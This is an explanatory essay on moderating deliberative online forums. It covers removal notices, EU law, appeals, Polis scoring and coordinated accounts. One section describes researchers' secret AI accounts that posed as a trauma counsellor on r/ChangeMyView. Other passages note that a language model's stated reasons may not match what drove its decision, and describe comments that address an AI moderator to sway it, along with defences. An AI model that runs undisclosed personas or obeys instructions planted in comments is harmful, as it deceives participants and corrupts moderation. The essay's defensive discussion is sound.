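Early studies mainly tested whether explaining a removal helps. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied Reddit users after removals and found that explanations can encourage people to keep taking part. It remained unclear whether those people had accepted the rules or learned to get around them. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work by comparing who sends the notice, what it is about and how it is worded.

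One dataset contains 11,795,036 notices in which Reddit moderators told a named user, in a comment, why they had removed something. The notices went to 9.3 million users in 61,261 subreddits from January 2021 to December 2025. Bots sent 86% of them, moderators' personal accounts 9%, and shared team accounts 5%. A notice from a team account is sent on behalf of all of a subreddit's moderators, so the recipient can't tell which of them made the decision.

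The researchers then scored what each user did next on three scales from 0 to 1. Their measure of self-censorship is a steep fall in posting, whatever the cause:

x = log(posts after / (posts before + 1))

self-censorship = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

The added 1 stands for the removed post. The constant 1.846 puts the midpoint at a drop in posting that only about 5% of users show in an ordinary month. The table applies the formula to four invented users.

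| Posts before, including the removed one | Posts after | Self-censorship score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.84 |

Resistance depends on the share of a user's later activity that moderators removed:

r = further removals / (later posts + further removals)

The resistance score stays close to 0 until *r* approaches a half, then rises steeply. Compliance is (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance). A user with eight later posts and two further removals has an *r* of 0.2 and a resistance score of about 0.002, so the study treats this person as almost perfectly compliant. Somebody who breaks the rules that often would still be a problem in a deliberative forum.

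Notices from bots had the best results. Self-censorship scores were on average 0.072 lower after a notice from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 0.085 lower than after one from a team account. Compliance was 0.045 higher for bots than for personal accounts and 0.078 higher than for team accounts. Differences in resistance were too small to matter, because most users in every group had no further removals.

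Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice as the routine application of a rule, while a notice from a person feels like a judgement of them. They think a team account is worse still because people can't easily tell whether it is human or automated, so they see nobody to appeal to and give up. The first explanation fits the figures better than the second. Self-censorship was highest with team accounts, but only 0.013 higher than with personal accounts, so hiding the moderator's name seems to matter much less than whether the notice comes from a bot.

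Another explanation is that about 55% of the bots' notices concerned the account itself, for instance that it was too new or unverified, compared with 18% of those from team accounts and 15% of those from personal ones. Someone whose account is too new can wait and post again without changing their mind. The formula also favours newcomers, because a single later post is enough to keep the self-censorship score below 0.07 for a user with no earlier posts.

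The bots' advantage persisted within every category of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting errors. But within a category, bots probably handle the clear cases while people handle the disputed ones. The researchers accept that their observational data can't establish cause and effect.

The study identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, which would misclassify a human moderator called Talbot. A bot can also deliver a decision that a human moderator made. Everyone in the data received a notice, so the study can't show whether explaining a removal works better than staying silent. A script that checks the age of an account also has little in common with a language model that judges whether someone ignored an answer.

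It would therefore be a mistake to put a bot's name on human decisions in the hope of better behaviour. That would also deceive people about who made the decision, which they need to know if they want to appeal.

### Why a longer explanation can backfire

The researchers also used software to count different kinds of words in the notices and combined the counts into features such as length and warmth. Longer, more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance. The association was much stronger for harmful or illegal content (a slope of 0.90 on the study's scale) and low-quality or unsourced content (0.80) than for account problems (0.19).

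Zhou and colleagues think that a long justification signals how serious the matter is and provokes people who already feel that their freedom is restricted. The causation could just as easily run the other way, with moderators writing more to the people who have behaved worst.

Notices that explained causes were associated with less resistance overall, so giving reasons does not in itself seem to provoke it. Notices with many connecting words, which the researchers took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning, were associated with less resistance when the problem was a post's formatting but more when it was the user's account. This may be because users can fix a title but can't change the age of their account.

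A warm tone was generally associated with less resistance, but notices that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with more resistance and less self-censorship. Forum operators who worry about silencing dissenters might accept more resistance in exchange for less self-censorship.

These findings are tentative because the researchers tested 480 combinations of wording with violation or sender, and only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They recommend short messages that appeal to concern for others when the violation is serious, and more reasoning when it is procedural. An operator can follow this advice without leaving anything out by putting the decision, the rule and the appeal link first and the detailed evidence underneath.

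### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An AI moderator can write a fluent explanation for every decision, but the explanation may be wrong. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations to users among the potential benefits of language models, and bias and invented output among the risks.

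A language model generates its stated reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what led to the decision. If the model gives its verdict first, the reason that follows can't have influenced it. Asking for the reason first helps a little, but something the model doesn't mention, such as the author's dialect, may still influence the decision. In the audit of reclaimed slurs, adding definitions to the prompt changed the stated reasons more consistently than the decisions.

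A forum can instead keep a record of facts that somebody else can check. For Martin's eleventh demand, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Rule 5, in the version published on 2 March |
| Passage | "Could someone share a source showing it won't increase crime?" |
| Score | 0.93 similarity to his previous demand |
| Threshold | 0.85 |
| Context | Links to the ten earlier demands and the three answers |
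| System | Names and versions of the model and the policy prompt |
| Decision | Posting limit, set by a human moderator after reading the thread |

The score and threshold show why the software flagged the comment, but not whether the flag was right. The forum can also test the quoted passage by rewriting it so that it no longer breaks the rule, then running the comment again. If the model still flags the comment, the passage can't be the whole reason. The forum can also swap the opinion, turning Martin's question into a supporter's demand for proof that the shelter *will* increase crime. Each version needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same text.

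Someone deciding an appeal needs to judge whether the rule and the quoted words justify the sanction, without knowing what happened inside the model. The same standard works for human moderators, who may also be mistaken about their own motives. However, no single appeal will reveal selective enforcement. Detecting it requires comparing many decisions, as in a full opinion-swap audit.

### Crossing words out instead of deleting them

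When a forum deletes a comment, other participants can't judge whether the moderator was right. Moderators of Big Issues Debate, the Ravelry group, usually struck through the offending words instead, leaving them readable. They gave their reason in the post itself. According to Shen and colleagues, the moderators deleted posts only for extreme spam or in one thread reserved for questions to moderators.

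This suits a deliberative forum because it preserves the argument. In an example the researchers reproduce, more readers had tagged the moderated post "agree" than "disagree". Deleting the post would have removed a view many of them shared, when only part of the wording broke a rule. Readers could also compare moderation decisions, and the group had a type of thread for debating its own policies.

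The comparisons fed complaints about uneven treatment, and the group became known across Ravelry for tension between members and moderators. This was partly because the rules were vague. "Behave civilly" leaves a lot to interpretation, and printing it beside a struck-out sentence doesn't explain why that sentence was uncivil. But visible inconsistency is still better than hidden inconsistency, because members can point to it and moderators can correct it.

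Ravelry's moderators didn't sign the reasons they gave for sanctions. This protects volunteers from harassment, but the sanctioned person can't tell which moderator made the decision. A fixed pseudonym for each moderator would be a reasonable compromise, since users could follow up with the same person and notice patterns in that person's decisions.

Crossing out text is the wrong remedy for threats or posts that reveal someone's address, because the harmful words remain legible. It can also humiliate the author. A forum can reduce the humiliation by displaying a neutral reason ("Rule 2: attacks another participant") and removing the strikethrough once the author rewrites the sentence.

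### What European law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 makes much of this compulsory. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that Article 17 applies to every hosting service (one that stores what its users post), including those run by the smallest businesses. The service must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes someone's content, stops their payments, or suspends their account or use of the service because of what they posted.

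Under the official text, which the Council of the European Union has published, the statement must cover:

- the measure and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it applies to
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
- any use of automation in detecting the content or making the decision
- the law or the term of service that the content breached, and why
- the ways to seek redress

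The service may issue the statement automatically. Husovec counts shadowbans among the restrictions that require one, so a forum that uses them secretly would break the law in most cases. A posting limit probably requires one too, because it partially suspends the service. A warning or a request for an apology does not require one.

A service doesn't have to provide a statement in three cases: the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial; the service has no electronic contact details for the person; or it is acting on an official order that has its own rules on giving reasons. Husovec notes that the first exception usually wouldn't cover war propaganda, because it isn't commercial. By the same reasoning, a forum that removes hundreds of copies of a political message would still have to explain the removal to the people who posted them.

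The right to complain covers fewer forums. Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' posts to the public. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform must pay the body's fees if the user wins. Users can also appoint an organisation to act for them, which could help a dissenter who has a good case but little time. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from both articles.

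How these rules apply to deliberative forums is partly a matter of inference from the law's definitions:

| Forum | Statement of reasons | Complaints and outside settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Large public debating site | Required | Required |
| Small company's public forum | Required | Generally exempt |
| Closed citizens' panel on a commercial platform | Probably required | Probably not, because the posts don't reach the public |
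| Free forum that a town council runs itself | Doubtful, because the law covers services normally provided for payment | Doubtful |

A council that the law doesn't cover would still be wise to follow it, because the council's decisions affect people who can't easily choose a different one.

### What a reversal rate measures

People choose whether to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of a moderator's accuracy. Suppose a forum imposes 1,000 sanctions, 100 people appeal and reviewers reverse 40 of the decisions. The reviewers have reversed 40% of the appealed decisions but only 4% of all sanctions, and neither figure is the moderator's error rate.

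The forum can estimate how many mistaken sanctions went unappealed by having reviewers check a random 100 of the 900 decisions that nobody contested. If they find 10 mistakes, there are probably about 90 among the 900. Adding the 40 successful appeals gives roughly 130 mistakes in 1,000 sanctions, more than three times as many as the appeals alone revealed. The people affected by those 90 mistakes may well include the ones a deliberative forum should worry about most, those who took the sanction as a sign that they weren't welcome and stopped posting.

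A low reversal rate is ambiguous as well. The decisions may be good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever the software recommended.

### Who should decide an appeal

Whether a human has to be involved became a public dispute in 2026. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on advanced AI, wherever the AI consistently outperformed existing methods. It reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. It planned to keep people in a key role for the most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

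In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year. AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

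The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded to the wider trend with a two-part series in July. It accepts that automation can spare people from reviewing horrific material for low pay, and that models may become more precise. But it argues that automated systems reproduce existing biases and make mistakes that disproportionately affect journalists, activists and marginalised groups. For example, it cites internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, according to which Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. EFF recommends that automation should help human moderators instead of replacing them, and that a person should decide every appeal promptly after hearing the user's side.

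Meta promises human judgement for the gravest decisions, while EFF wants it whenever somebody appeals. Meta's test results don't settle how much is needed, because sexual solicitation is a much clearer category than sealioning, and error rates can be lower overall but higher for some groups. But human review has often been poor. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* condemns the company's cuts to its safety teams, but also lists slow or inadequate responses to appeals among the older system's failures.

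For most deliberative forums, EFF's position is the better one, mainly because they get few enough appeals for a person to review. Meta has to moderate billions of posts, but a forum with 1,000 participants might get 30 appeals a month, which would take one person less than eight hours at 15 minutes each. A person is also more likely to catch the model's mistakes than a second run of the same model, and participants can hold that person to account. In a very large consultation, AI could collect the record and put urgent appeals first, but a person should still make the decision.

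Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee that they influence it. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews the research on combined human and machine moderation and identifies 14 factors that affect whether human involvement is meaningful. Definitions of a "human in the loop" vary widely, so an operator can claim to have one without promising much.

The reviewer of an appeal should be someone other than the moderator who imposed the sanction, and should read the thread and the person's objection before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the decision and enough time to think about it. The operator can test reviewers by mixing 20 deliberately wrong sanctions into the appeals. A reviewer who upholds 15 of them is adding very little. These cases should be invented so that no real participant suffers for the test.

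Appeals should also be decided while the person can still take part in the discussion. In a one-hour video meeting, a supervisor should review a mute within a minute or two. After a successful appeal, the forum should restore any comment it removed, delete the violation from the person's record and add the case to the examples it uses to test the AI. It should also tell any participants who saw the sanction that it was reversed.

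### Two notices to Martin

Suppose the moderator has just limited Martin to one post a day in the shelter thread. Many forums would send something like this:

> We have restricted your account for violating our community guidelines. Our systems detected behaviour consistent with bad-faith participation. Further violations may lead to additional action.

Martin can't tell from this what he did, what he may still do or when the restriction ends. He doesn't know whether a person was involved, and he has no way to appeal. If he is sincere, he will probably conclude that the forum is punishing him for opposing the shelter. A better notice would be:

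> Martin, until 9 a.m. on 16 March you can post once a day in the shelter thread, plus one reply to each question someone asks you directly. You can post as usual everywhere else. Rule 5 reads: "If people have answered your question, say what is missing before you ask it again." You have asked eleven times for a source showing that the shelter won't increase crime. People have given you police figures from a nearby town, a study of similar shelters and the operator's safety plan. You haven't responded to any of them. You are welcome to oppose the shelter, and your first question is still up. If you tell us what is wrong with any of the three answers, we will lift the limit early. Software flagged the repetition and drafted this notice. Priya, a moderator, read the thread and set the limit. If you think she got it wrong, you can press "Appeal" before 16 March. A different moderator will read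 your reasons and reply within one day.

This notice is much longer than the first, and the Reddit results are a reason not to add more. The forum could put the list of answers behind a link, but Martin might then miss what he is supposed to respond to.

Suppose Martin appeals and writes that the study covered only family shelters, while this one is for single men. He has now said what one of the answers is missing, which is all he had to do under Rule 5, so the reviewer should lift the limit and let someone in the thread answer him. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether Martin was sincere all along.

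## Coordinated accounts and forum designs that limit the damage

A posting limit works on Martin because he has one account. If he ran sixty, each could ask for a source once, and no single account would have a record that justified even a private notice. An AI moderator that judges accounts one at a time would miss this, while one that looks for groups of similar accounts might mistake sixty real neighbours for one person acting in bad faith. Organisers can avoid some of these judgements by designing the forum to limit the harm any participant can do.

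### What each design prevents

Enríquez and colleagues describe platforms that limit how often people comment, or require them to engage with others' views before adding their own. Other forums remove replies, time each turn or check who is taking part. The entries below are inferences from how each design works.

| Design | What it prevents | What people can still do | Cost to sincere participants |
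|---|---|---|---|
| No direct replies | Insults and endless questions aimed at one person | Vote dishonestly or submit junk | Nobody can ask what a statement means |
| A limit on contributions | One account crowding out the rest | Flood the forum from many accounts | A lone dissenter can't answer everyone |
| One verified person per account, under a pseudonym | One person running many accounts | Organise a campaign of real people | Less privacy, and no access for people who can't pass the check |
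| Timed turns | Long speeches | Waste each turn | Less time for people who speak slowly or need an interpreter |

A limit on contributions gives a disruptive person a reason to open a second account, so it works best with some check on identity.

Coordination isn't bad faith in itself. If a tenants' union asks sixty members to vote against a rent proposal, that is ordinary politics, provided each member is a real person who can ignore the request. If one person uses sixty accounts to vote against it, that is cheating, but the votes may look the same in both cases.

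### How Polis handles bad statements

Polis deliberately does not let participants reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) that this makes it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic. Conveners still have to screen out bad statements.

Polis screens statements before display by default, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains it. This stops abuse before anyone reads it but delays sincere statements, and people who vote early and never return won't see the late ones. Screening afterwards avoids the delay but exposes some participants to the abuse. A convener can't reverse a rejection, and restoring the text requires entering it again as a new statement. Gelauff notes that the software ignores any votes already cast on a rejected statement when it forms groups.

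Polis can also limit the damage from junk without a convener. It shows statements in a partly random order, and a statement's chance of appearing next depends on its priority:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A and P are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass, N is the number of votes so far, and E is higher for statements that help distinguish opinion groups. The last factor gives new statements a temporary boost. The table applies the formula to invented votes, with E set to zero.

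| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---:|
| None | 5.06 |
| 15 agree, 3 disagree, 2 pass | 0.89 |
| 2 agree, 18 disagree | 0.04 |
| 20 pass | 0.00001 |

After twenty people have voted "pass" on a line of gibberish, hardly anyone else will see it. But the formula also works against dissenters. The statement that 18 of 20 people opposed is about 23 times less likely to appear next than the popular one, unless a high E makes up the difference. Twenty coordinated accounts could also bury a new statement by voting "pass" before others vote. Conveners should therefore check which statements stopped appearing early and who voted on them first.

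The Computational Democracy Project's advice on what to reject is good for dissenters. Its *Extremism* tells conveners to keep opinions they consider extreme unless they are abusive or hateful, because extreme opinions are "very useful signal". It argues that the votes will show whether an opinion really is extreme, and that people with supposedly extreme views often agree with many other statements. This advice is easier to follow on Polis than in a threaded discussion, because an offensive opinion can't start a quarrel there.

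Conveners still reject a lot. The first row below comes from Small and colleagues, and the others come from Bhatia and Sukthankar's *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (2024).

| Conversation | Statements submitted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regulation of Uber, Taiwan, 2015 | Nearly 200 | About half |
| Life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2018 | 896 | 289 (32%) |
| Four national issues, New Zealand | 752 | 294 (39%) |

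In Taiwan, the facilitators removed statements that were unclear or irrelevant, or that repeated an earlier point, so most of the people who wrote them may not have been trolls. The facilitators were stricter than Polis now recommends because the software didn't yet choose which statements to prioritise.

Rejecting duplicates also makes flooding less effective. If fifty people submit the same sentence, the convener can accept one copy, and all fifty can vote for it. But a convener who doesn't understand a minority's concerns may treat two different points as one. The project advises keeping both if they differ subtly in meaning.

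Gelauff found that participants chose to pass on rejected statements significantly more often than they disagreed with them. This is mildly reassuring, because a convener who mainly removed unpopular opinions would probably have removed statements that drew a lot of disagreement. But the finding doesn't cover statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted.

Polis doesn't tell authors about rejections, so a sincere author can't correct the problem and may conclude that the organisers didn't want to hear the opinion. According to its *Forum Etiquette & Moderation*, the city consultation site Be Heard Regina emails authors, names the rule they broke and invites them to revise and resubmit. The Computational Democracy Project recommends that Polis conveners publish all the statements afterwards and mark the ones they rejected. This lets outsiders check for bias, but it comes too late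 for the author to take part again.

### Language models as screeners

Bhatia and Sukthankar tested whether a language model could take over the convener's screening. They gave Mixtral, an open-weight model, the statements from the Bowling Green conversation and the four in New Zealand, and compared its decisions with the conveners'. The simplest of the eight prompts, which let the model answer "accept", "reject" or "unsure", worked best, with an average F1 of 0.24 and a false positive rate of 6%. A prompt with a more detailed set of seven labels reduced the false positive rate to 2%, but its F1 was only 0.08.

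On the Bowling Green statements, the best prompt's scores imply that the model caught only about 49 of the 289 that the convener had rejected, and wrongly rejected about 36 of the 607 that the convener had accepted, a false positive rate of 6%. If the model had worked alone, roughly two in five of its rejections would have been mistakes by the convener's standard.

Part of the problem was that the model read each statement separately, so it couldn't detect repeated points. Longer inputs often exceeded its limits or the computer's memory. Current models are far more capable, and Tessler and colleagues note that the amount of text the leading ones can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A model could now compare a new statement with every earlier one, which should help it find duplicates, though operators still need to test it against their own conveners' decisions.

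A model could be more useful before the author submits anything. Small and colleagues suggest showing people similar statements as they type, so that they can vote on one of those instead. This would reduce the convener's work and show the author why another copy isn't needed. If the author thinks the existing statement doesn't express their point, the software should let them submit their own anyway and leave the decision to the convener.

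### Bowling Green in 2025

Bowling Green used Polis again in 2025, this time to help plan its next 25 years. In *We Asked. You answered*, Innovation Engine (2025) reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, participants submitted 3,940 ideas, and more than half drew at least 80% agreement.

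Innovation Engine's report doesn't give the number of statements the organisers rejected, so it is unclear how much of this agreement depended on screening. The organisers published their moderation strategies, according to the American Planning Association's *Making Sense of Emerging Practice*. A consultation should also publish the number of rejections for each reason, because rejecting 300 duplicates would raise different concerns from rejecting 300 off-topic statements.

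Some far-fetched ideas stayed in for voters to judge. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a planning document based partly on the votes, reports mixed or negative reactions to flying cars and to some of the more extreme land-use proposals. These reactions support the advice to let voters judge extreme opinions, but only for extreme policies. They don't show what would have happened if someone had submitted a stream of attacks on the town's refugees.

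The site invited anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the Kentucky county, and the organisers collected no personal information. That protected people who wanted to criticise their employer or the county government, but it also means nobody can tell from the data whether the 7,890 participants were all different people or had all spent time in the county.

A national follow-up called We the People recruited about 2,500 people from every congressional district. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* quotes the pollster Scott Rasmussen as saying that the organisers chose participants at random. Random selection makes it much harder to bring in sixty accounts, but it also prevents residents with something to say from signing up. A local consultation could use both an open site and a random sample, and check whether they favour the same proposals.

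### A score that protects small groups

If organisers rank statements by the overall share of people who agree, a large group can outvote a small one on everything. Polis therefore also calculates a score for agreement across groups. Small and colleagues define it as the product, over all the groups, of

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The votes include passes, and the added numbers give a group that hasn't voted a value of one half. The software multiplies the groups' values, so a statement needs support in every group to score well.

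Suppose 80 of 100 people in a large group agree with a statement, as do 15 of 20 in a small group. The score is 81/102 × 16/22, or about 0.58. If 60 coordinated accounts then vote against the statement, overall agreement falls from 79% to 53% whichever group they end up in, but the drop in the score depends heavily on the group.

| What the 60 accounts do | Large group | Small group | New group | Score |
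|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay away | 81/102 | 16/22 | | 0.58 |
| Join the large group | 81/162 | 16/22 | | 0.36 |
| Join the small group | 81/102 | 16/82 | | 0.15 |
| Form their own group | 81/102 | 16/22 | 1/62 | 0.01 |

The score protects members of a small group by giving their agreement as much weight as the large group's. This also gives others a reason to take over the small group or pose as a new one.

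Polis assigns accounts to groups based on their votes. It records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills in missing votes with the average for that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map and looks for between two and five clusters. To join the small group, the accounts would have to vote like its members on most other statements, which is tedious for a person with sixty browser windows but easy for software. Polis also leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, but this stops only people who make very little effort.

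Accounts that oppose nearly everything would probably form their own group. They would lower most scores, so the ranking might change less than the scores. Accounts that blend into an existing group and oppose one statement would lower only that statement's score, and organisers are less likely to notice this.

Organisers can look for both by recalculating the scores without accounts that arrived in a sudden burst or voted almost identically. If the ranking changes a lot, they should investigate before anyone uses the results. They shouldn't just delete the accounts, since the burst may have followed a union's email to its members. It also helps to publish each group's level of agreement next to the score and show how that level changed over time. In the example, readers would see that the small group supported the statement by three to one until 60 new members arrived.

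Other rules that protect minorities have the same weakness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting participants challenge an AI's summary when it misrepresents them, with a limit on challenges so that nobody can flood the system. Members of less represented groups would get a higher limit, for example 3 + 2(1 − p) per round, where p is their group's share. A member of a group with a 10% share would get 4.8 challenges, compared with 3.4 for a group with 80%. The higher limit is fair to real minorities, but anyone who can pose as a member of one would get it too. A forum shouldn't drop such rules for this reason, but it needs a better check on identity wherever it uses them.

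### Misstating a view to the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine goes further than Polis by preventing participants from interacting at all. Tessler and colleagues argue that this makes people less concerned about looking good, and perhaps more willing to say what they think. But if someone misstates their view, nobody can test it with a follow-up question.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, and that strategic misstatements could skew the result. Suppose a group is considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. One member would accept 16 for local elections but writes that any change would be a disaster, hoping to pull the group's statement towards no change. In a discussion, another member could ask them about local elections, but the system takes the opinion as written.

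The Habermas Machine has some protection against exaggeration because it combines rankings of drafts, so hating a draft counts no more than placing it last. An earlier system compared how strongly people liked each draft. One of its methods considered only the most dissatisfied member, so the best tactic would be to sound as dissatisfied as possible. Exaggeration can still affect the Habermas Machine's first rankings, because a model predicts them from what people write. Members later rank the leading drafts themselves and can reject a skewed one, but only if a better one is available.

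The critique round is more vulnerable because it tended to give minority views extra weight, which would also help someone who invented an objection. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could also amplify minority views deliberately by changing the voting rule, though this would increase the risk.

Nobody knows how much strategic behaviour matters in practice. Tessler and colleagues say the system's complexity makes its effects hard to predict, but that people who use the system repeatedly may learn to manipulate it. They call for research on detecting insincere input, encouraging honesty, and designing voting rules that account for some dishonesty. They also leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the result. Until someone tests this, organisers should treat the group's statement as a proposal to discuss rather than a decision.

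Organisers can also make it harder for coordinated members to dominate. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. If the organisers assign seats at random, 60 coordinated members have less than one chance in a thousand of holding a majority at even one table. If people choose their own seats, the 60 could fill six tables, which could then form a majority when the system combines the results of ten tables.

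### Consensus and the last dissenter

Critics object to consensus as a goal even when everyone is sincere. Besides Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two others. Palomo Hernández argues that choices about what a system optimises, what data it learns from and how it combines opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

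These objections matter for moderation because a system that aims for agreement can make a persistent dissenter look like an obstacle. Refusing to agree is no evidence of bad faith. If nine people accept a draft and the tenth keeps rejecting it, the tenth may be a saboteur, or may be the only one who would lose their home under the plan.

Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. They say common ground need not mean shared beliefs, and a group's statement could include both where people agree and where they still differ. That would be much fairer to the tenth person, provided the disagreement is actually included. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would require every draft to list unresolved conflicts and include at least one minority criticism. It would also test where each passage came from by removing one person's contribution and regenerating the passage.

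The same test could help organisers find manipulation. If removing one person's opinion changes the whole statement, a human should read that opinion, because it may be sabotage or the best argument in the group.

### Accounts run by AI

Language models have made it much easier to create sixty convincing participants, which until recently took a lot of people or a lot of time. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts in the community for months to test how persuasive they were. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without the consent of users or moderators, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor.

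The experiment is a problem for any moderator that judges good faith by conduct. An AI account can be polite, answer every question and correct a breach when someone points it out, so it can pass every test described so far while lying about who it is. Its invented experiences do particular harm in a deliberative forum, where people are supposed to give weight to testimony.

Researchers have warned about AI swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that keep separate identities but coordinate their actions. A swarm could make a rare opinion look common, or make a dissenter feel that everyone disagrees. Older systems for finding troll accounts relied partly on how often an account repeated itself, which a language model can easily avoid by rewording the same point.

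Judging by writing style is not a good alternative. Gilbert (2026) moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, and describes the problem in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Users increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI, and the accused are often real experts. The accusations fall disproportionately on people with disabilities and people learning English. The moderators remove public accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake, and some wrongly accused users have withdrawn from the community.

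A forum should distinguish between an AI account and a person who uses AI to write. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their English still has their own view and can explain it. A sensible rule would ban undisclosed AI accounts that no person is responsible for, and allow help with wording. If a moderator suspects an account, it's better to check privately whether a person is behind it than to run the comments through an AI detector.

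### What an identity check costs

The most direct defence against sixty accounts is to give each eligible person only one. This doesn't require real names in the discussion. One organisation can check that someone is eligible and give them a single-use code, and another can run the forum and accept the code without learning whose it is. Neither organisation alone can link names to comments. Participants write under a fixed pseudonym, so a moderator can still follow one person's record.

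This protection fails if the two organisations share their records or somebody steals both sets. In a small town, neighbours may also recognise a person from the story they tell. A council employee who wants to criticise the council may decide the risk is too great and say nothing.

Checks also exclude people. Suppose the town discussing the homeless shelter mails a code to every registered address. Martin will get one, but the people who would sleep in the shelter won't. The town could also ask libraries and existing shelters to hand out codes in person, which would make fraud a little easier but include the people most affected.

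An identity check can't prove that someone is sincere, or even that they write their own comments. A verified resident can let a chatbot run their account or sell their verification code. But sixty votes would require sixty verified residents, which is much harder to arrange than sixty email addresses.

Verification can be limited to the parts of a forum where the number of participants on each side matters. On a platform like Polis, organisers could let anyone submit a statement, since they screen statements anyway, and count only the votes of verified people. Someone afraid to register could still put an argument in front of everyone. For a low-stakes discussion with no vote, verification probably takes away too much anonymity, and a limit on new accounts would be enough.

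### False reports and comments aimed at the AI

Coordinated accounts can also use the moderator against other participants. If a forum automatically hides any comment that five people report, five accounts working together can hide any comment they choose. Small and colleagues see the same danger in letting participants moderate Polis, and say that any such system would have to stop people from using it to suppress others.

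Moderators should use reports to decide what to read first, but the forum should never hide a comment because of reports alone. Forty reports of one comment should lead to one review, because they may all come from the same person, and the reviewer shouldn't see the number before deciding. The forum could also give more weight to reports of the same comment from people who usually disagree with each other, as X's Community Notes does with ratings. This makes a false reporting campaign harder, but coordinated accounts could prepare by voting on opposite sides to appear to disagree.

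A forum may stop accepting an account's reports once a human has confirmed that the account repeatedly reported plainly legitimate comments. It shouldn't punish people for reports that merely turned out to be wrong, because targets of harassment who fear a sanction for misjudging the rules may stop reporting.

Some people will address comments to the AI moderator to try to change its decision about themselves or an opponent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* lists this kind of manipulation among the risks a system should withstand. In the version of Polis that Small and colleagues describe, the grouping isn't vulnerable to it because the software uses only people's votes, not the text of the statements. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, processes everything people write. The Bowling Green consultation was partly vulnerable, since Polis grouped the voters but a Google language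 model later sorted and summarised their ideas.

Telling the model to judge comments rather than follow instructions in them helps, but it doesn't always work. Operators should also limit what the model can do, because a model that can only label comments for review does much less harm when someone fools it than one that can ban people. If part of a comment seems to address the model, the operator can remove that passage, have the model review the comment again, and see whether the decision changes.

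Forum operators shouldn't treat every comment that mentions the AI as an attempt to manipulate it. For example, "The AI here is biased and should stop hiding our comments" is a complaint about moderation, and a human should answer it.
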